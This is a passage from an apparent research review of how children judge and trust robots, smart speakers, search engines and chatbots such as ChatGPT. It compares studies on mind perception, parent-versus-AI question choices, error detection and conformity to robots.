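Severson and Carlson (2010) raise another possible explanation for the mixed answers, which is that children who say a robot has feelings may be pretending, as they might with a doll. A child who only pretends that a robot knows things has no reason to believe what it tells her. But preschoolers learn new words from robots, and learn more readily from accurate ones, so pretending cannot explain everything they say about what robots know. *Anthropomorphizing Technology* (2021) suggests instead that researchers may be using an outdated standard. Children who grow up with talking machines may not think of talking as something only humans do, so a child who says that Alexa talks to her may not be mistaking it for a person.

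Group averages cannot show whether individual children see a machine as something between a person and a device, since a sample split between those two views would also produce an intermediate average. Better evidence would be individual children who give the same unusual combination of answers about several different machines.

### Thought, feeling and body

Asking what children think a machine can do has been more productive. Psychologists use "mind perception" to mean the capacities for thought, feeling and bodily sensation that a person attributes to something. Many of them divide these into agency, the capacity to plan and act on purpose, and experience, the capacity to feel. Weisman and colleagues use three dimensions instead. One includes remembering and choosing, another includes love and knowing right from wrong, and the third includes hunger and tiredness. Children attribute different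 capacities to different machines. In a 2023 study by Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir, four- to eleven-year-olds tended to say that Alexa could think and feel but could not be hungry.

In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) used the three-part model to test whether the kind of mind a robot is said to have affects children's trust in it. They showed 287 children aged six to nine, in three samples, pictures of Nao robots that were identical except for color. An experimenter described each robot. The thinking robot could figure things out, remember things, make choices and talk to others. The feeling robot could be happy or sad, feel love, and know what was nice and what was mean. The bodily robot could get hungry, tired and sick, and could feel pain. A fourth robot could do none of these things.

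The first two samples rated the robots from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot"). The experimenter also told the second sample, 96 children, what each robot could not do and checked that they had understood. Their average ratings were as follows.

| Question | No mind | Thinking | Feeling | Bodily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How similar is it to kids like you? | 0.52 | 1.32 | 1.46 | 1.40 |
| Would you want to be friends with it? | 1.27 | 2.03 | 1.98 | 1.75 |
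| How nice is it? | 1.56 | 1.94 | 2.45 | 2.02 |
| Would you like to learn from it? | 0.99 | 2.02 | 1.62 | 1.51 |
| How smart is it? | 0.79 | 2.28 | 1.51 | 1.34 |

Children rated robots with any kind of mind higher on every measure. They thought the feeling robot was the nicest, but they most wanted to learn from the thinking robot. These distinctions mostly emerged at about age seven or eight, largely because older children thought less of the other robots. For example, older children rated the feeling and bodily robots as less smart than younger children did, but both groups rated the thinking robot about equally smart.

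The first sample, of 95 children, had heard only what the robots could do. They rated all three robots with minds at about 1.9 for similarity to themselves, well above the 1.3 to 1.5 in the table, although the two samples rated the mindless robot similarly (0.39 and 0.52). The comparison is rough because the samples were made up of different children, but children who hear that a robot has one human capacity seem to assume that it has others.

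In the third sample, 96 children chose between robots. Half decided which of two robots had named an unfamiliar object correctly, as in the classic task. The other half heard that two robots had given different amounts of stickers, toys or cookies to children who had none, and said which robot's amount they would give. Each child made nine choices, three for each pair of robots.

From age seven and a half, children took the thinking robot's word over the feeling robot's on an estimated 63 percent or more of trials, and this preference grew with age. In the sharing task, they had no preference between the two at any age. From eight and a half, they favored the thinking robot in both tasks over the bodily robot, whose only known abilities were getting hungry, tired and ill. They never reliably favored the feeling robot over either of the others.

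The result for words is convincing but perhaps not very surprising. Only the thinking robot's description included remembering things and talking to others, which comes close to saying it would know what things are called. The result for sharing is weaker, because the children did not know how much any robot had given and so could not pick the more generous one. Their indifference does not show that they would ignore a feeling robot's example if they could see it. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi urge caution about the sharing result, since they went back to the shorter descriptions and did not check comprehension. They also left out the mindless robot, so the choices show which kind of mind children prefer in an informant, but not whether they would disbelieve a robot without one.

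### Whether accuracy counts without a mind

Brink and Wellman's experiments with three-year-olds come closer to testing that. *What makes a good robot teacher?* (Young, 2020) describes the published version. In the first of its two parts, 60 children watched videos of a woman asking an accurate and an inaccurate Nao robot the names of things like a hairbrush. After the word-learning questions, the children said whether the robots could think for themselves and choose to move, and whether they could feel pain or be scared. The more strongly children believed the robots could think and decide, the more they favored the accurate one.

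In the second part, 47 other three-year-olds saw two faceless blobs that looked a bit like plastic sea urchins. The researchers called them machines, and a hand pulled a string to make each one speak in the same robotic voice as before. The children recognized which machine had been right but did not consistently trust it afterward. Whether they believed the machines could think made no difference to whether they trusted it.

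Brink and Wellman conclude that a robot's apparent agency is critical to whether young children trust what it tells them. This is plausible, but the blobs differed from the robots in too many ways to be sure. They had no faces or limbs and did not interact with the woman. The string may matter most, because a toy that speaks when someone pulls its string is usually playing a recording. One correct recording about a hairbrush is no evidence that the next will be correct, so three-year-olds who ignored the machines' past accuracy may have been reasoning well.

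The link between agency and trust among the children who saw the robots is also only a correlation. More advanced three-year-olds might both give fuller answers about a robot's mind and keep better track of its mistakes. Slightly older children can judge a machine by its accuracy even when it has no face. The Chinese preschoolers in the previous section, who were about four on average, trusted accurate voice assistants and distrusted inaccurate ones. Unlike the blobs, however, a voice assistant answers the person speaking to it.

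### Whether connected devices share what they know

A child who rightly believes that a machine stores information may still be wrong about where. Two connected smart speakers, unlike two people, can both draw on information given to only one of them. Dietz, Outa and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of AI Mind*, tested whether children understand this. In their videos, a man named Scotty told a smart speaker in his office that his favorite song was, for example, "The Wheels on the Bus". He then told a second speaker, in the dining room, that it was actually "The Itsy Bitsy Spider". Both speakers had the same voice and name, Paisia. Scotty went back to the office and asked the first speaker to play his favorite song, and the video stopped. Other participants watched the same script with two women, both named Paisia, in place of the speakers.

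The 57 adults mostly expected the first woman to play the old song and the first speaker to play the new one. The 131 children, aged three to eight, made no such distinction. By age five they expected the speaker, like the woman, to know only what Scotty had told it directly. The oldest children with several speakers at home may have been beginning to answer differently, but there was no statistical evidence for this. The children's answers were reasonable, because nothing in the script explained that the speakers were connected. They applied what they knew about people, and their answers about the two women correlated strongly (0.66) with their scores on standard tests of false-belief understanding.

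A child who thinks the kitchen speaker and the bedroom speaker have separate minds could trust them too much if she checks one against the other, because she will take a matching answer as confirmation. Suppose two informants are each right 80 percent of the time about questions with two possible answers. If they are independent, they are right in 94 percent of the cases where they agree (0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04)). If both draw on the same source, the figure is still 80 percent. Dietz and colleagues studied memory for a favorite song, not facts, so whether children check devices this way is an open question.

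### Brain activity during a conversation with a chatbot

Speakers like these followed fairly fixed patterns, whereas a chatbot built on a large language model can carry on a story with a child. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) had 23 children aged five and six make up stories with Fluffo, an animated red panda that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The children also told stories with a parent, and then with Fluffo and the parent together. Only two had used an AI chatbot before.

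Afterward the children answered yes-or-no questions about what Fluffo could do, and each area was scored from 0 to 5. Fluffo averaged 4.44 for knowing and learning, 4.00 for seeing and hearing, 3.71 for imagination and 3.57 for emotions. Parents scored higher in every area, but the gap was smallest for knowing and learning. The researchers had introduced Fluffo as a character who lived in the nearby mountains, so some children may have been answering about the red panda in the story rather than the computer program.

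During the sessions, the children wore caps with light sensors that measured blood oxygen in the front of the brain. Eighteen children provided usable data. When they were alone with Fluffo, those who believed more strongly that it could see and hear had more activity in the right dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (correlation 0.68), a region people use when thinking about what others think. When the parent joined in, the correlation reversed (−0.66). Kim and colleagues suggest that children who think a chatbot can perceive them work harder to figure out its intentions, and that a parent's help makes this easier.

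The study's design weakens the evidence for the reversal. The session with both partners always came last, when Fluffo was no longer new. The researchers also measured activity in each session against the child's average over all three, so a child with high activity in one session was bound to have lower values elsewhere, which makes the two correlations partly the same finding. Children with more activity when alone with Fluffo also tended to say they felt more scared at the end, but this result was exploratory, and the average rating was 1.27, close to the minimum of 1. Kim and colleagues did not measure whether children believed anything Fluffo told them.

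### Whether humanlike design raises trust

Designers usually try to make these machines seem social and trustworthy, as Hoehl and colleagues (2024) note in *Honest machines?*. Whether this makes children trust the machines more depends on which humanlike features the designers use.

A robot's appearance affects what children think of it. In *A Robot Is Not Worth Another* (2020), the mental states that children attributed to humanoid robots varied with the robot's looks and the child's age. Appearance has a less obvious effect on whom children believe, since the five-year-olds who preferred an accurate Nao to a mistaken woman did the same with the truck-shaped Cozmo. In *Creepiness Creeps In*, Brink, Gray and Wellman showed 240 people aged 3 to 18 either a machinelike robot or a very humanlike one. Only those older than nine found the humanlike robot creepier. Brink and Wellman (2017) suggested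 that robots for young children might look more human or seem to have minds of their own, but that designers might want to avoid humanlike looks in robots for older children.

Three-year-olds did not consistently rely on the accurate sea-urchin machine, even though these machines had the same voice as the Nao robots, so a voice alone is not enough, at least at that age. Conversation probably matters more. Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, reviewed 35 studies from 2022 to 2025 and concluded that coherent conversation is enough for children to see a chatbot as humanlike, whatever it looks like. They also describe a "dual consciousness" in which children hold conflicting ideas about what the chatbot is. Their review covers children's social responses and does not establish that children believe a more humanlike chatbot more often.

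The clearest effects come from machines that respond to people. Hoehl and colleagues describe an experiment in which two-year-olds copied what a robot was trying to do only if it had first made eye contact with them. Similarly, the preschoolers preferred to ask the attentive DragonBot. In both cases, a small change in the robot's behavior affected whether children treated it as someone to learn from, even though it looked no more human.

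Van Straten and colleagues (2023) studied a robot that told eight- to ten-year-olds that it was a machine without human psychological capacities. The children felt less trust in it and less close to it, apparently because they saw it as less humanlike. This is fairly direct evidence that seeming human raises children's feelings of trust, but a child who feels less trust in a robot may still accept what it says about volcanoes.

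Children who trust a machine because it seems human could also be slow to stop trusting it when they should. According to *Robot-Assisted Autism Therapy (RAAT)*, a review of research on robots in therapy, autistic children who saw a robot as more humanlike were less likely to learn to distrust it. This is only a correlation in one group of children, but designers should worry about it, because making a machine seem more human could raise children's trust without making the machine more accurate.

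### Liking, wanting to learn and believing

Much of the confusion about humanlike design comes from using "trust" for three different things. A child may like a machine, want to learn from it, or believe a particular claim it makes, and a feature that increases one may not affect the others. Children found the feeling robot the nicest of the four, but it had no advantage when they chose between words. In *Hurry Up, We Need to Find the Key!* (2021), children played with a robot that stressed either avoiding failure or achieving success. They liked the cautious robot more (4.93 against 4.66), but the researchers found no significant difference in how competent or trustworthy the two seemed. With only 56 children and such high ratings, the study could have missed a small difference.

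Kim and colleagues found something similar when they asked 19 children which storytelling session was best. Eight chose the one alone with Fluffo and only four the one alone with a parent, yet the children had exchanged more than four times as many turns per minute with their parents. Neither their preferences nor the number of turns depended reliably on how humanlike they thought Fluffo was, though the sample was small. So a child's fondness for a companion, or even reliance on it for company, is poor evidence that the child believes what it says.

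Wanting to learn from a machine is close to believing it, but not the same. In the second sample of Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi, children's desire to learn from the robots fell with age, while their estimate of the thinking robot's intelligence did not. Some older children may have found robots less appealing as teachers but just as likely to be right.

### Why older children may trust machines for other reasons

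Hoehl and colleagues argue that children come to trust information from machines more as they stop seeing machines as humanlike, which suggests that this trust does not depend mainly on seeming human. In their view, young children see too much social agency in machines, while older children and adults see less of it but tend to overtrust what machines tell them. They cite Noles and colleagues (2015), who found that five-year-olds and adults preferred a search engine to a person for information, while younger children mostly preferred the person. In a study by Wang and colleagues (2019), adults preferred the internet to a teacher, while children preferred the teacher. Hoehl and colleagues also cite an experiment by Robinette and colleagues (2016), in which every adult followed a robot guide during what seemed to be a fire, although half of them had just seen it navigate badly.

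The argument is persuasive about how the reasons for trust change, but less so about overtrust. Preferring a search engine to a person is sensible if the search engine is right more often, and adults following a robot through smoke are in a very different situation from ten-year-olds doing homework. Trust may also rise with age only for certain machines. In the word-guessing game of Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, older children trusted Nao less than younger ones did. Hoehl and colleagues also acknowledge that some apparent age differences may be generational, since today's adults did not grow up with talking devices.

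Some children probably trust a machine, without seeing it as a person, because they believe it contains all the answers. *Young Children and Voice Search* (2019) describes older studies in which 8- and 11-year-olds, but not 5-year-olds, thought computers already stored the result of every possible calculation. Some 12- to 16-year-olds believed the entire internet was inside a single computer. A child who believes this has good reason to trust a search engine and would probably trust a chatbot too. But a chatbot composes its answers and can get them wrong even when the right answer is easy to find online.

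Experience with robots may change children's views of them in the same way that age does. Bernstein and Crowley (2008) found that four- to seven-year-olds who had more experience with robots credited them with more intelligence but fewer psychological characteristics. If the same is true of chatbots, the children who best understand that a chatbot has no feelings may also be the most willing to accept its factual claims.

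## Which questions children take to a machine and which to a person

By about age seven, children tend to take factual questions to a machine and questions about someone's personal life to a person who knows them. Even a child who thinks a computer contains all the answers may doubt that it knows what her best friend had for breakfast. Younger children make this distinction less clearly. Children might take questions about what other people think and feel to either a machine or a person, and in 2026 researchers in Sweden reported that six- and eight-year-olds would rather take them to ChatGPT than to their parents.

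### Facts and personal matters

*Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants* (Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch, 2022) reports two studies, each with 40 children aged four and five and 40 aged seven and eight, using a voice assistant that was new to them. In the first study, the children heard the assistant and a friend of the experimenter answer several kinds of questions, including factual questions and questions about the experimenter. Older children trusted the assistant more than younger children did on factual questions, and trusted the friend more on questions about the experimenter. In the second study, the children chose whom to ask, and the same two preferences grew with age. Children's endorsements also predicted what they later remembered, so their choice of informant may well affect what they learn.

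*Is the Device Always Right* (Girouard, 2021), a conference abstract that seems to describe the same research, adds that younger children trusted the device even for personal information about the researcher. They may not have realized that a device can only know such things if somebody has told it. Part of what changes between ages four and eight is probably children's understanding of what a machine cannot find out. Newer products make this harder to judge. *Talking to machines* (2026), a report by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, notes that both AI assistants and AI companions now offer memory and personalization. A chatbot that remembers last week's conversation may know the name of a child's best friend.

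The children's preferences in the second study were not related to whether they had a voice assistant at home or to how capable of knowing things they thought each informant was. The latter is more surprising, because taking facts to the device and personal matters to the friend looks very much like a judgment about who knows what. Questions about an informant's general abilities may be too broad to detect such a judgment, since a child can think people are cleverer than devices and still ask the device about Saturn. With 80 children, the researchers could also have missed a weak relationship.

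*The Epistemic Trust of 3- to 6-Year-Olds in Digital Voice Assistants* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that, among children in China, trust varied with the subject of the question as well as with the type of informant and its accuracy.

### Choosing to ask a device and believing it

A child may ask a smart speaker a question because she expects a good answer or because talking to it is fun. In *Children prefer to learn from smart devices*, Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues (2021) measured asking and believing separately in an experiment with 30 children aged five and six. Each child met an Amazon Echo and a person called Sami, and then saw pictures of a tarsier, a thorny dragon and an okapi, chosen because they are obscure animals. For each animal, the child chose whether to ask the Echo or Sami where it came from. The two then gave different answers, and the child said where she thought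 the animal came from.

Wojcik and colleagues had predicted that children would prefer to ask the person and to endorse the person's answers. Instead, the children chose to ask the Echo on roughly 70 percent of trials (converted from log-odds) and endorsed its answer on roughly 60 percent, though only the preference for asking it was statistically reliable. The researchers concluded that children enjoy using smart devices but do not trust them more than people.

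The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is thin. Given the study's standard error, the true rate of endorsement could plausibly have been anywhere from about 47 to 73 percent, a range that includes both no preference and a preference as strong as the one for asking. Two features of the procedure could also have affected endorsement. Sami was in the room, and Wojcik and colleagues suggest that some children may have felt they ought to side with the person to avoid hurting Sami's feelings. On the other hand, Sami's answers were rather odd, and children who knew that Alaska and Antarctica are cold might have doubted that a small furry animal with huge eyes lived in both.

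In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 310 children aged four to six over Zoom. Each child chose between a human and the voice assistant they knew best (Alexa, Siri or Google) for science questions, such as how fish breathe underwater. The human was "a child like you" for 143 children and a teacher from their school for the other 167. In both groups, more children preferred to ask the device than the human, and more preferred the device's explanations.

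For each topic, one of the two explanations was circular. The circular explanation of why lights turn on was that someone has turned on the switch and it gives us light, while the better one mentioned a complete circuit and a flow of electricity. Haber and colleagues suggest that children judge people, but not devices, by the quality of their explanations. Their first experiment fits this reasonably well. In the second, however, children mostly endorsed the device over the teacher and were more likely to do so when the device gave the good explanations. When the teacher gave the good explanations, children were evenly divided over who was better at answering science questions, so good explanations helped the teacher but did not put the teacher ahead.

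Haber and colleagues also used an unusual measure of endorsement. The experimenter asked whether the child liked what the device or the human had said, and a child can like an explanation without thinking it is true. They acknowledge that the informants were not equally familiar, since the child knew the device, while the teacher and the other child were just pictures. But the experimenter read every explanation aloud, so the fun of hearing a machine talk cannot explain the result.

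Six-year-olds in the second experiment favored the teacher more than four-year-olds did. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch found the opposite age trend for facts. Four-year-olds have not started kindergarten, so they may have had less reason to think of a teacher as someone who explains how airplanes fly.

### Google, the internet and teachers

Researchers have also compared people with search engines, which provide information but have no voice or personality. Girouard-Hallam (2024), in *Children's beliefs about search engines*, asked children aged four to eight whether a teacher or a technological source would have the better answer to various questions. Older children chose Google more often, and the teacher less often, than younger children did. Children also endorsed Google and the internet more than an unfamiliar search engine, so Google's name evidently influenced their choices.

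She asked children aged seven to ten about events at different times. Endorsement of Google rose with age for today's events but stayed level for yesterday's. This could be a sensible distinction, since a teacher who has been in class all morning may not have heard the news. *Children's trust in Google's ability to answer questions* (Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch, 2025) seems to report the same studies, with a total of 164 children.

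In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026), the psychologists Lauren Girouard (Girouard-Hallam in the earlier papers) and Susan Gelman summarize their research on thousands of children. They write that by age seven, children often prefer technological sources to peers, teachers and other adults for science facts, current events and even predictions about the future. Preferring a search engine is reasonable for science facts and current events, but no website contains the score of next week's game. A child who expects to find it on Google is probably applying a rule that works for established facts too broadly.

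Children don't always prefer technology to people. *(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy* (Guerrero, Sebastián-Enesco and colleagues, 2020) tested 57 seven-year-olds, 57 ten-year-olds and 57 university students in Toledo, Spain. Participants got a booklet of questions, such as how many eyes a jellyfish has, with two conflicting answers to each. One answer was from their own science teacher, with a photo, and the other was from a specialized website, with a picture of Google's homepage. The seven-year-olds had no preference. At the start, the ten-year-olds chose the teacher's answer about 66 percent of the time and the university students about 63 percent.

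The booklet also included a familiar question that one source got wrong, giving "cratting" as the word for the sound dogs make. Nearly everyone spotted the mistake, but it did not make them trust that source less on the next questions.

Guerrero and colleagues also describe more fully the earlier study by Wang and colleagues, in which adults preferred the internet to a teacher and children did not. Older children more often took the teacher's answer on trivia, such as which color Americans like best. Children of all ages had no preference on scientific and historical questions, such as how long Mars takes to orbit the sun.

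Much of the disagreement may arise because the studies gave children different information. Girouard-Hallam asked who would have the better answer, so children could go only by what they thought of the source. In Toledo, children saw both answers, and many may have picked the one that sounded right to them, such as a plausible number of eyes for a jellyfish. Most participants switched between the sources from one question to the next. The teacher was also someone they knew, and the questions came during a science lesson. A seven-year-old could believe that Google knows more than teachers do and, without contradicting herself, have no particular reason to choose its answer over her own teacher's.

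Girouard has described the overall age trend as an inverse U. An episode of the podcast Parenting Understood (2025) summarizes her findings as showing that young children are skeptical of technology and that trust peaks at around seven to ten, then declines. This pattern matches her own studies of younger children, but not the four-year-olds who preferred Alexa to a teacher. Girouard is an author of much of this research, so more tests of the curve by other groups would be useful.

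### A parent or ChatGPT

In nearly all these studies, the human was a stranger, a teacher or an imaginary child, and the machine could hold only fairly limited conversations. Kim Astor and Gustaf Gredebäck of Uppsala University, with Katja Kallin and Adam Ström, had children choose between their own parent and a chatbot that could converse freely. Their preregistered study appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* in September 2026, and SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes it in detail.

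In 2025, 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds took part. Each child could use a smartphone to reach a parent in a nearby room and an iPad to talk with ChatGPT through its Advanced Voice Mode. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to give age-appropriate answers and ask no follow-up questions. Parents answered as they normally would.

The children first chatted with ChatGPT for about five minutes and saw a short demonstration of what it could do. They were then given 21 questions, seven of each kind. Factual questions were about topics such as the distance to the moon. Personal questions were about the child's own life, such as her first word as a baby. Social inference questions were about interpreting other people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but doesn't say anything. For each question the child picked one source, and only that source answered. The microphones were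 muted between turns so that a parent could not tell when the child had chosen another source.

Astor and colleagues scored each kind of question from −7, if the child always chose the parent, to +7, if the child always chose the AI. A child who chose the AI for five questions and the parent for two would score 5 − 2 = +3. Adding 7 to an average score and dividing by 2 gives the average number of questions for which children chose the AI. The six-year-olds' average of +2.23 on factual questions therefore means they chose the AI for about 4.6 of the 7 questions on average.

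| Kind of question | Score at age 6 | AI chosen at age 6 | Score at age 8 | AI chosen at age 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | +2.23 | 4.6 of 7 | +2.09 | 4.5 of 7 |
| Social inference | +2.74 | 4.9 of 7 | +2.83 | 4.9 of 7 |
| Personal | −2.60 | 2.2 of 7 | −4.26 | 1.4 of 7 |

The researchers had predicted the results for factual and personal questions but made no prediction about social ones, because children might think either that people understand people best or that such questions have correct answers that a knowledgeable source can supply. Children chose the AI slightly more often for social questions, such as one about a puzzling stare, than for factual ones, such as the distance to the moon, but the difference was not statistically significant.

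Astor and colleagues point out that social inference questions have no single answer that anyone can check. What a stare means, for example, depends on who is staring and why. The researchers also say that a chatbot's answers could influence how children come to understand other people, though the experiment did not test this.

The wording of the question in SmarterArticles' account may have favored the AI. It asks about "someone", and a parent knows no more than ChatGPT about an unnamed person. If a child wanted to know why her cousin had gone quiet at dinner, her mother would be much better placed to answer, and the child might well realize that. So the results show that children will ask a chatbot about people in general, but not necessarily about people they know.

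### Knowing more and still making mistakes

When Astor and colleagues asked children who knows the most about things, 51 percent said the AI, 23 percent said their parent and 26 percent said both knew the same amount. Only one of the 35 eight-year-olds named the parent, compared with about 15 of the 35 six-year-olds. Yet 94 percent of the eight-year-olds said the AI could make mistakes, compared with roughly 70 percent of the six-year-olds. Both figures for the six-year-olds are worked out from the overall percentages, including the 82 percent of all the children who said the AI could make mistakes.

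A child can consistently believe that an AI knows more than a parent and that it can make mistakes, though Astor and colleagues call this a "developmental paradox". Suppose an eight-year-old thinks the AI gets 95 out of 100 questions right and her father gets 80. She should say that the AI knows more and that it can make mistakes. A six-year-old who thinks a computer is never wrong has a less accurate view, even if she says that her father knows more. A child can also agree that a source can make mistakes without knowing how often it makes them or being able to recognize a particular one.

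The eight-year-olds thought more highly of the AI than the six-year-olds did, but the two groups' choices on factual and social questions were almost the same. On personal questions, the eight-year-olds turned to their parents more. One child explained, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me." Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch found a similar pattern with a much simpler device, except that their older children also preferred the device more for facts. The six-year-olds in Uppsala had just spent several minutes finding out what ChatGPT could do, which may have left less room for an increase with age.

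### Why the children may have chosen the AI

The simplest explanation is that the children thought ChatGPT knew more. They were probably right about facts, since few parents can say offhand how far away the moon is. Some children may also have assumed that a source that knows about everything else knows about people, and so taken social questions to it too. But Astor and colleagues did not ask the children why they chose as they did, so there may be other reasons.

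Children in an experiment may choose to ask a machine because it is novel. Talking to an iPad that answers in a lively voice is more of a treat than calling a parent in the next room. A child can also ask her parent the same question on the way home, but she may not get another chance to ask ChatGPT after the experiment.

The personal questions put a rough upper limit on how much novelty could explain. If the fun of using ChatGPT led children to choose it for a fixed share of questions, regardless of subject, that share could be no larger than the share of personal questions for which they chose it, which was 31 percent at age six and 20 percent at age eight. Eight-year-olds chose ChatGPT for 70 percent of social questions. If novelty explained 20 percentage points of that, they still chose it for 63 percent of the remaining social questions ((0.70 − 0.20) / 0.80). The same calculation gives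 56 percent for their factual questions, and for six-year-olds it gives 56 percent for social questions and 50 percent for factual ones.

In this extreme case, novelty would account for all of the six-year-olds' preference on facts but only part of the eight-year-olds' preference on social questions. The calculation would underestimate the effect of novelty if novelty acted mostly as a tiebreaker. A child who is sure that only her mother remembers her first word will ask her mother, however much she likes the iPad, but she may choose the iPad every time she has no idea who would know better.

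The time children spent with ChatGPT beforehand is another concern. It was fair in one sense, since the children had known their parents all their lives. But ChatGPT had the child's name and interests, and the demonstration showed its competence just before the choices began, while the parents gave no similar demonstration.

Wojcik and colleagues had suggested testing children with the human on a phone or video call, so that they would not feel obliged to side with a person in the room. In the Uppsala study, the parent was on a phone and could not tell when the child chose the AI. This should have made it easier for children to show what they preferred, but the results may overstate how often children would choose a chatbot with a parent sitting beside them.

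According to SmarterArticles, Astor and colleagues acknowledge further limits. They tested one AI system with a fairly homogeneous sample in one Swedish academic city, and children elsewhere may differ in their experience with chatbots and with parents who have time to answer. They also tested the two age groups in separate waves, so differences between six- and eight-year-olds could partly reflect changes in ChatGPT or in how familiar children were with it. Only the chosen source answered, so no child had to choose between conflicting answers from a parent and the AI. Many children who prefer to ask ChatGPT about a stare might still believe their mother if she disagreed with it.

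### Questions about health

Murugavel and Girouard asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 whom they would rather go to with questions about their own health (*Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, an undated student symposium abstract). Almost all of them chose a doctor over a chatbot (98 percent) and over a grownup (96 percent). Between a grownup and a chatbot, 60 percent chose the grownup and 40 percent chose the chatbot.

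Children almost unanimously chose the doctor, which shows that they do not prefer machines for every factual question. They seem to look for relevant expertise, and a doctor has medical knowledge and can also examine them. Choosing between a grownup and a chatbot was harder because each has only one of these advantages. Children's reasons included how credible the source was (38 percent), their beliefs about technology (29 percent), what people can and cannot do (19 percent) and their comfort or relationship with a person (19 percent). They recognized that a chatbot is fast and perhaps accurate but cannot feel what they feel. The unnamed grownup was also a weaker option than a parent would have been, since a parent knows about the child's past illnesses.

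Children may expect different things of a chatbot depending on its purpose. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), young people aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots, and their ideas of what made one trustworthy varied with its subject. For at least some of them, trustworthiness could depend on whether the chatbot did its job rather than whether its answers were correct. Someone who wants a health chatbot to be comforting could therefore trust one that comforts them but gives wrong answers.

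Many older children already ask AI about their health. In early 2026 the eSafety Commissioner surveyed 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17. *Who's Raising Our Children* (Leaver, 2026) reports that 78 percent had used an AI assistant such as ChatGPT and 54 percent had used AI for personal or social reasons. A third had asked for advice about physical health, a third about what to do in a particular situation, and a fifth about their mental health and well-being. These last shares seem to refer only to the 54 percent, in which case about 18 percent of the whole sample had asked AI about physical health.

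Doctors are rarely available at ten in the evening, so these figures do not show that children choose AI over a doctor. Most of those who discussed personal issues with AI had not intended to when they started using it for things like homework, finding information or entertainment.

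## What children do when a machine is wrong

Children who ask a chatbot about their homework or health will sometimes get a wrong answer. To avoid being misled, a child has to notice the mistake and, if she already had her own answer, keep it when the machine gives a different one. Ideally, she would also trust the machine less the next time she asks it something similar. Children can manage one of these steps without the others. For example, a child may see that a robot is wrong but repeat its answer to avoid disagreeing, or catch a chatbot's arithmetic mistake but still believe everything else it says.

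### Noticing the mistake

Preschoolers easily notice when a robot misnames a ball, but school-age children ask machines about things they know less well. Whether they notice a mistake seems to depend mostly on whether they could have answered the question themselves. In *When the Robotic Maths Tutor is Wrong*, Helal, Holthaus and colleagues had 77 primary school pupils in Years 3 to 5 (roughly ages 7 to 10) do math with Pepper, a humanoid robot running on ChatGPT. Most pupils in every year could tell the robot's correct answers from its incorrect ones, and those who had answered a question correctly themselves were better at spotting errors. So pupils are least likely to catch a tutor's mistakes on problems they can't yet solve, which are the ones where they most need its help.

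Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, tested 26 middle-school girls on harder material. In two workshops at an American university, the girls marked screenshots of five ChatGPT answers as correct, incorrect or unsure. Three of the answers were wrong: a long multiplication, a list of research papers on machine learning, and instructions for adding a line break to a comment in Google Docs. The girls marked these wrong answers "correct" 59 percent of the time, most often for the instructions (73 percent) and least often for the multiplication (51 percent). The paper gives this breakdown only for the wrong answers, so it does not show whether the girls could tell right answers from wrong ones or just tended to say "correct".

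The girls' reasons for trusting an answer had little to do with its content. Some trusted the Google Docs instructions because they came in numbered steps, and some trusted the list of papers because it had dates and the titles seemed related. Others trusted the multiplication because ChatGPT showed its working, or because they thought a computer could not get arithmetic wrong. ChatGPT's answer to 32,874 × 34,918, as the paper gives it, was 1,147,010. The correct answer is 1,147,894,332, about a thousand times larger. Rounding both numbers down to 30,000 gives 900 million, which would have shown that something was wrong.

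In one workshop, a few girls noticed something odd in the working and started multiplying for themselves, and others copied them. Only 36 percent of that group (about 5 of 14) called the answer correct, compared with 67 percent (about 8 of 12) in the other workshop, where few girls tried the multiplication. The groups were small, but the difference suggests that many of the girls who were fooled could have caught the error if they had thought to check.

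These screenshots date from ChatGPT's early days. Chatbots have since become much better at arithmetic, so children have fewer chances to catch an obvious mistake. The remaining mistakes are more likely to involve things children cannot check on paper.

Having reference material at hand may not help people much in spotting a machine's errors. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied people learning science and technology online from a chatbot that made factual errors. Most participants struggled to detect the errors even with reading materials and the internet available, and the errors they missed harmed both their learning and their confidence in their own ability. The abstract doesn't give the participants' ages, so the study is not evidence about children in particular. But if the participants were adults, there is little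 reason to expect children to do better.

Children get better at spotting errors as they grow up. In an unfinished study, *Age Related Differences in Children's Recognition of Errors made by AI Chatbots*, Bakhtiari and Girouard showed children aged 7 to 14 statements by two adults, two doctors or two chatbots and asked which of the two had made an error. Among the first 149 children, younger ones identified the error less often. The errors were grammatical, so the age trend probably reflects reading skill as much as any understanding of chatbots. The children also knew that there was an error to find, which a child using a chatbot for homework would not.

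### Three robots and a wrong answer

A child may notice an error and still give in. In the best-known test of this, in the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after a group of his assistants had all given the same wrong answer aloud. People who almost never made mistakes alone went along with the group about a third of the time.

Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, replaced the human assistants with robots. They told 43 children aged seven to nine, at a school in Plymouth, England, that the task was an eye test. Twenty-one children did it alone with the experimenter. The other 22 sat at a table with three Nao robots. On each of 18 trials, the robots took turns saying which of three lines matched a fourth, and the child answered last. On 12 of the trials, all three robots gave the same wrong answer.

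According to the University of Plymouth, children scored 87 percent alone and 75 percent with the robots. The drop came from the 12 trials on which the robots were wrong. On the other six, children with robots did, if anything, slightly better than children alone, so the robots were not just distracting them. When the robots were wrong, 74 percent of the children's wrong answers matched the robots'.

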